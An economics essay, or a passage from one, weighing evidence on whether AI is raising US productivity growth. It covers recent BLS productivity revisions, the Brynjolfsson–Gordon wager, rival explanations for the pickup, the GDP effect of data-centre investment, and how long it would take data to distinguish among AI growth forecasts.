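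The Nasdaq index, which includes many technology companies, fell by 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002 and took 15 years to regain its peak. An investor who held the S&P 500 for ten years from March 2000 and reinvested dividends lost more than a quarter of the money after inflation. Investors in 1999 were right that the internet would transform business, and American productivity kept growing fast until 2004, but they overestimated how long the fast growth would last and how much of the gains would reach shareholders.

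### Accuracy ten years ahead

Professional forecasters have a long enough survey record to judge, and it is mediocre. They were years late in noticing both the start and the end of the computer boom, and their long-range forecasts for many countries were too high. The 2026 survey's median of 2.5 percent is close to growth in the preceding five years, so forecasters may again be extrapolating from the recent past.

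Superforecasters have a better record, but it comes from tournaments where most questions closed within about a year. There is less evidence that they can forecast the economy of 2050, or AI. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave about a 2 percent chance, and AI experts about 9 percent, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI system did so that year. Both groups badly underestimated the speed of AI progress, which is a reason to trust their probabilities for AI scenarios less but doesn't show that their views about growth are wrong.

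Bond rates can be checked against even fewer outcomes. The US government first issued inflation-linked bonds in 1997, so their ten-year rates can be tested over only two separate ten-year periods so far. British data go back to 1985, which allows four.

Nobody has a record of forecasting growth under conditions as unusual as the survey's rapid scenario. The survey's forecasts for 2025 to 2029 can be scored in 2030, but among the conditional forecasts, only those for the scenario closest to what happens will be tested.

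## What US productivity data show so far

Official statistics now cover nearly seven years of the 2020s, enough for an early check on forecasts for the decade. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, output per hour in US nonfarm business grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest rate since the third quarter of 2020. Growth over the past four quarters was 2.4 percent. Since the end of 2019 it has averaged 2.3 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019.

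The pickup of 0.8 percentage points a year is as large as many forecasts of what AI will eventually add. But productivity growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year since 1947, so growth in the 2020s looks ordinary by postwar standards, though much faster than in the previous decade.

The size of the pickup also depends on the dates compared. Productivity jumped early in the pandemic and then fell back, and Chad Syverson thinks this was mostly a measurement problem caused by changes in who was working and how hard firms used their equipment. In an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, he therefore starts in mid-2022 and finds growth of about 2.2 percent a year, against 1.5 percent in the 2010s. Philip Luck of CSIS compares 2.4 percent since 2022 with 1.3 percent from 2013 to 2019. The pickups are 0.7 and 1.1 points, and the 0.4-point gap between them is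 several times Acemoglu's forecast for AI.

### How far one quarter can move

Quarterly productivity growth is reported at an annual rate, which multiplies a small change by about four. Output per hour rose 1.2 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, or 4.9 percent at an annual rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate, published on 5 November, was 3.6 percent (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). Three weeks later, government statisticians raised their estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). The productivity estimate then rose too, with an extra 0.3 percent of output adding 1.3 percentage points to the annual rate.

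Other recent quarters have moved in both directions.

| Quarter | First estimate (annual rate) | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% in March 2026, and no more than 4.9% by December |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

The December figure in the first row is inferred from the bureau's description of 4.9 percent as the highest rate since 2020, which would be wrong if the bureau still put the third quarter of 2025 at 5.2 percent.

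Longer averages are steadier, but they change too. The December revision raised four-quarter growth from 2.1 to 2.4 percent. In March 2026 the average since 2019 rose from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, partly because the bureau lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 and partly because it added the fourth quarter of 2025.

Some of the detailed figures are odd for a technology boom. Manufacturing productivity has grown only 0.3 percent a year since 2019 and fell slightly over the past year. Productivity at nonfinancial corporations, which produce much of nonfarm business output, grew 5.0 percent over the same four quarters in which productivity in the whole nonfarm business sector grew 2.4 percent. The two output figures come partly from different source data, so it would be unwise to rely on either alone.

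### The wager between Brynjolfsson and Gordon

Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have bet on this series. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in private nonfarm business averages more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The stake is $400, and Brynjolfsson told Marketplace that it is more of a reputational bet (*Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*, 2025).

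Gordon thought 1.8 percent was high by recent standards, since by his figures productivity had grown only 1.1 percent a year in the 2010s. He expects AI to help, but less than electricity or computers did, and doubts that it can automate enough of today's tasks to matter much. He considers smartphones and apps minor compared with the replacement of horses by trucks. Brynjolfsson expects AI to raise productivity after a period of investment, a pattern called the J-curve, and to do so faster than electricity did because AI needs no special hardware or skills to use. When he made the bet, he also cited biomedicine, renewable energy, remote work and government stimulus as reasons to expect faster growth.

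Brynjolfsson is well ahead. Ten years at 1.8 percent multiply productivity by 1.195. Growth of 2.3 percent a year over the 6.75 years to the third quarter of 2026 has already multiplied it by 1.166. The growth still needed over the remaining 3.25 years is

$$\left(\frac{1.018^{10}}{1.023^{6.75}}\right)^{1/3.25}-1\approx 0.8\%\ \text{a year}$$

This counts from the end of 2019. Starting from the level of the first quarter of 2020 should change the answer only slightly.

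If productivity growth returned to the slow pace of 2007 to 2019, the decade would average 2.0 percent and Brynjolfsson would still win. For Gordon to win, growth would have to stay below 0.8 percent for more than three years. That is possible, since growth was about that slow in the early 2010s. Revisions could also help him. If the bureau cut the average so far by 0.2 points, the amount it rose in March, Gordon would win with growth below 1.2 percent.

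Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* (2023) first gave Brynjolfsson a 48 percent chance, and a later Metaculus forecast was 66 percent. Only 14 people contributed to the later forecast, and the arithmetic above suggests it is too low.

A win for Brynjolfsson would not show that AI was the cause, because the bet measures output per hour regardless of what raised it. The 1.8 percent threshold is below the postwar average, so in 2020 a forecaster who had no view on AI but expected growth to return to that average would have taken his side. A loss would not discredit Gordon's whole outlook either. In *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), he predicted that productivity in the total economy would grow 1.3 percent a year for 25 to 40 years after 2007, or roughly 1.6 percent on the bet's measure. Growth on that measure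 has averaged about 1.8 percent since 2007.

### Is AI behind the pickup?

Brynjolfsson thinks AI has begun to raise US productivity. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) summarises his February article in the Financial Times. The government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while GDP seemed to be growing well, so output per worker must have risen quickly. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and wrote that the economy was entering a "harvest phase". He added that several more periods of growth would be needed to confirm a trend.

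Later data have weakened his case for 2025. Fourth-quarter GDP was then on course to grow 3.7 percent, but the estimate in Brown's chart is only 0.2 percent. Official productivity growth for 2025, as reported by CME Group, was 2.2 percent, down from 3.0 percent in 2024, which is evidence against a harvest beginning in 2025. Brynjolfsson also benefits if firms believe his argument, because he co-founded Workhelix, which helps companies adopt AI. That is no reason to dismiss the argument, which anyone can check against public data.

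Imas (2026), in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, changed his mind in March and also took the large upward revision to the data as a sign of gains from AI. Productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, according to FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). However, Daniel Rock, another Workhelix co-founder, thinks the gains now in the statistics probably come from the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to show up (*AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*).

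The timing suggests that generative AI does not explain the whole pickup. Syverson dates the acceleration to mid-2022, months before ChatGPT's release, when AI investment was still small relative to the economy. Workers were changing jobs and founding businesses at unusually high rates then, which may have started the acceleration. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve also trace the pickup to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They expect AI's effects to become large and persistent, but most firms still use it lightly or not at all.

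Comparing industries avoids some of the timing problem. If AI is raising productivity, growth should have picked up most where firms use AI most. Syverson measured how much each sector's contribution to national productivity growth changed from 2007–2019 to 2019–2025, then compared that change with the share of the sector's firms that had adopted AI. The correlation was positive but weak enough to be due to chance. It more than doubles without retail, where productivity accelerated although few firms use AI. Syverson rightly warns against dropping an inconvenient sector, since with so few sectors one could get almost any answer that way.

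Other industry studies also find a link between AI and productivity too small to explain the national figures. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that industries with more AI adoption grew faster, but that adoption explained little of the overall change, most of which came from a few industries. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, found that the industries most exposed to AI have grown faster, but that they were already doing so earlier. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, found in their baseline model that AI raises productivity, though they qualify the result.

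Comparisons across industries better support Luck's rival explanation, that firms raised output per hour without new technology, by letting go workers they had kept on through the pandemic. The industries that had kept on the most workers later cut the growth of hours the most. None of six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with the chatbot Claude, predicted which industries would make the largest cuts. Nationally, growth in hours slowed while output kept growing at its earlier pace, as after the 2009 recession. In the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from about 3 to 5 percent a year.

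However, Luck's industry data end in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. Firms can also shed surplus workers only once, so if this were the main source of productivity growth, that growth should already be fading. Yet productivity has grown 2.4 percent over the past year, even though hours have stopped falling and rose 0.2 percent. Hiring remains weak, at 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter (Mutikani, 2026, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*). A few more quarters of strong productivity growth would be hard to reconcile with Luck's account.

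A further explanation is that firms are using their existing buildings and machines more. Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, makes this case in Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason* (2026). He finds that total factor productivity (TFP) has barely changed while output per hour has risen 2.5 percent in a year, and he attributes the difference to longer factory runs, fuller hotels and busier servers. The San Francisco Fed's measure of TFP, which adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment, grew 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026. But a single year of TFP data is very noisy, and Syverson says that the pattern he finds in labour productivity since 2022 also holds for unadjusted TFP. AI use also accounts for some of the activity on servers, so busier servers are not entirely separate from AI as a cause.

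Usage data suggest a modest role for AI. Korinek and colleagues' starting figures imply a TFP gain from AI of 0.1 to 0.16 points a year since 2024. That is between an eighth and a fifth of the pickup, and most of the rest probably has other causes. Executives increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), but AI's effects are not yet clear in national figures.

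### Growth from building data centres

AI has a more visible effect on GDP through investment. According to the Richmond Fed, *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) finds that AI investment in computing equipment, software, research and data centre construction already affects the figures. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that without data centres and information technology, US growth in the first half of 2025 would have been 0.1 percent at an annual rate (reported in Fortune, 2025).

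Furman's number overstates the effect because much of the equipment comes from abroad. When a company buys a $100 server that contains $60 of imported parts, investment rises by $100, but statisticians subtract the $60 of imports, so GDP rises by only $40. In general, AI investment contributes

$$\text{contribution}\approx s\,g_I-m\,g_M$$

percentage points to growth, where $s$ is AI investment as a share of GDP, $g_I$ its growth rate, $m$ the related imports as a share of GDP and $g_M$ their growth rate. Suppose investment is 2 percent of GDP and rises 40 percent in a year. It adds 0.8 points before imports, and about 0.3 points if 60 percent of the equipment is imported. Soto and colleagues found that the net contribution was meaningful from 2025 to early 2026 but varied a great deal, because imports cancelled much of the investment in some quarters. The boom also competes with other projects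 for builders, electricity and credit, and neither calculation allows for what those would have produced.

Spending on data centres raises growth only while the spending is rising. If the company in the example spends the same amount next year, GDP stays higher but gets no further boost. If AI investment halved from its new level, the drop would take about 0.6 percentage points off growth.

Using AI affects growth differently from building the infrastructure for it. Construction adds to both output and hours worked, so building a data centre does little for output per hour. Once the centre opens, workers have more capital to work with and output per hour rises, although total factor productivity (TFP) need not. TFP rises when a law firm or a hospital gets more done with the same staff and equipment. Statisticians can't cleanly separate gains from added capital and gains in TFP, and Soto and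 colleagues note that gains from AI may be counted in the wrong category.

A fall in investment would be an informative test, because productivity gains from using the technology should continue after it. Technology investment slumped after 2000, but productivity kept growing fast for about four more years, which is good evidence that firms had learned to use what they had bought.

### Telling the forecasts apart

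How long it takes to detect an AI effect depends on its size. Yearly productivity growth has had a standard deviation $s$ of about 1.4 points since 1990. An effect of $\Delta$ points a year stands out from the noise, at two standard errors, after roughly

$$n=\left(\frac{2s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

years.

| Added growth (points a year) | Example | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Acemoglu, CBO | About 800 |
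| 0.7 | Aghion and Bunel | 16 |
| 1.5 | Goldman Sachs | 3 to 4 |
| 2.8 | Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 1 |
| 13 | Growth of 15 percent a year | One or two quarters |

These times are optimistic because they assume we know what growth would have been without AI. The pickup since 2019 is only about 1.5 standard errors above the previous average, which fits the San Francisco Fed's finding that a new fast-growth period is only slightly more likely than not.

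GDP data can provide evidence against the muted forecasts but can't confirm them. Those forecasts would look most plausible if productivity growth fell back to about 1.5 percent by 2028 while hiring recovered and AI use kept spreading. Growth that stayed near 2.3 percent would be weak evidence either way, since that is close to the postwar norm. Growth of around 3 percent through 2030 would be hard to reconcile with AI contributing a tenth of a percentage point, unless something else had also raised growth.

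That same 3 percent is roughly what the upper moderate forecasts require, and it should come with faster output growth, as in the 1990s, and not just weak hiring. Corrected TFP should rise by about a point a year, and the growth gap between industries that use AI heavily and the rest should widen. Industry data could show this widening by about 2028, some years before the national average is conclusive. A jump in productivity during a recession would not count as evidence, because firms cut their least productive work first, which raises output per hour even as the economy shrinks.

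Explosive growth would be obvious almost at once. GDP growth of 4.3 percent in the third quarter is well within the ordinary range, but 10 percent would be far outside it. Ordinary growth in 2027 would refute only the forecasts that expect explosive growth soonest, such as Musk's, because the Anthropic Institute's scenarios diverge mainly after that year. An earlier sign is the share of work done with AI, which was about 1.4 percent in mid-2026. It would need to reach about 8 percent by mid-2028 to match the Institute's extreme scenario, 5 percent for the substantial one and 2.5 percent for the modest one.

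The bureau will publish its first estimate for the fourth quarter of 2026 on 4 February 2027. Based on the table, that figure will provide almost no evidence for or against any forecast below the explosive ones. The last figure needed to settle the wager should come out in early 2030.
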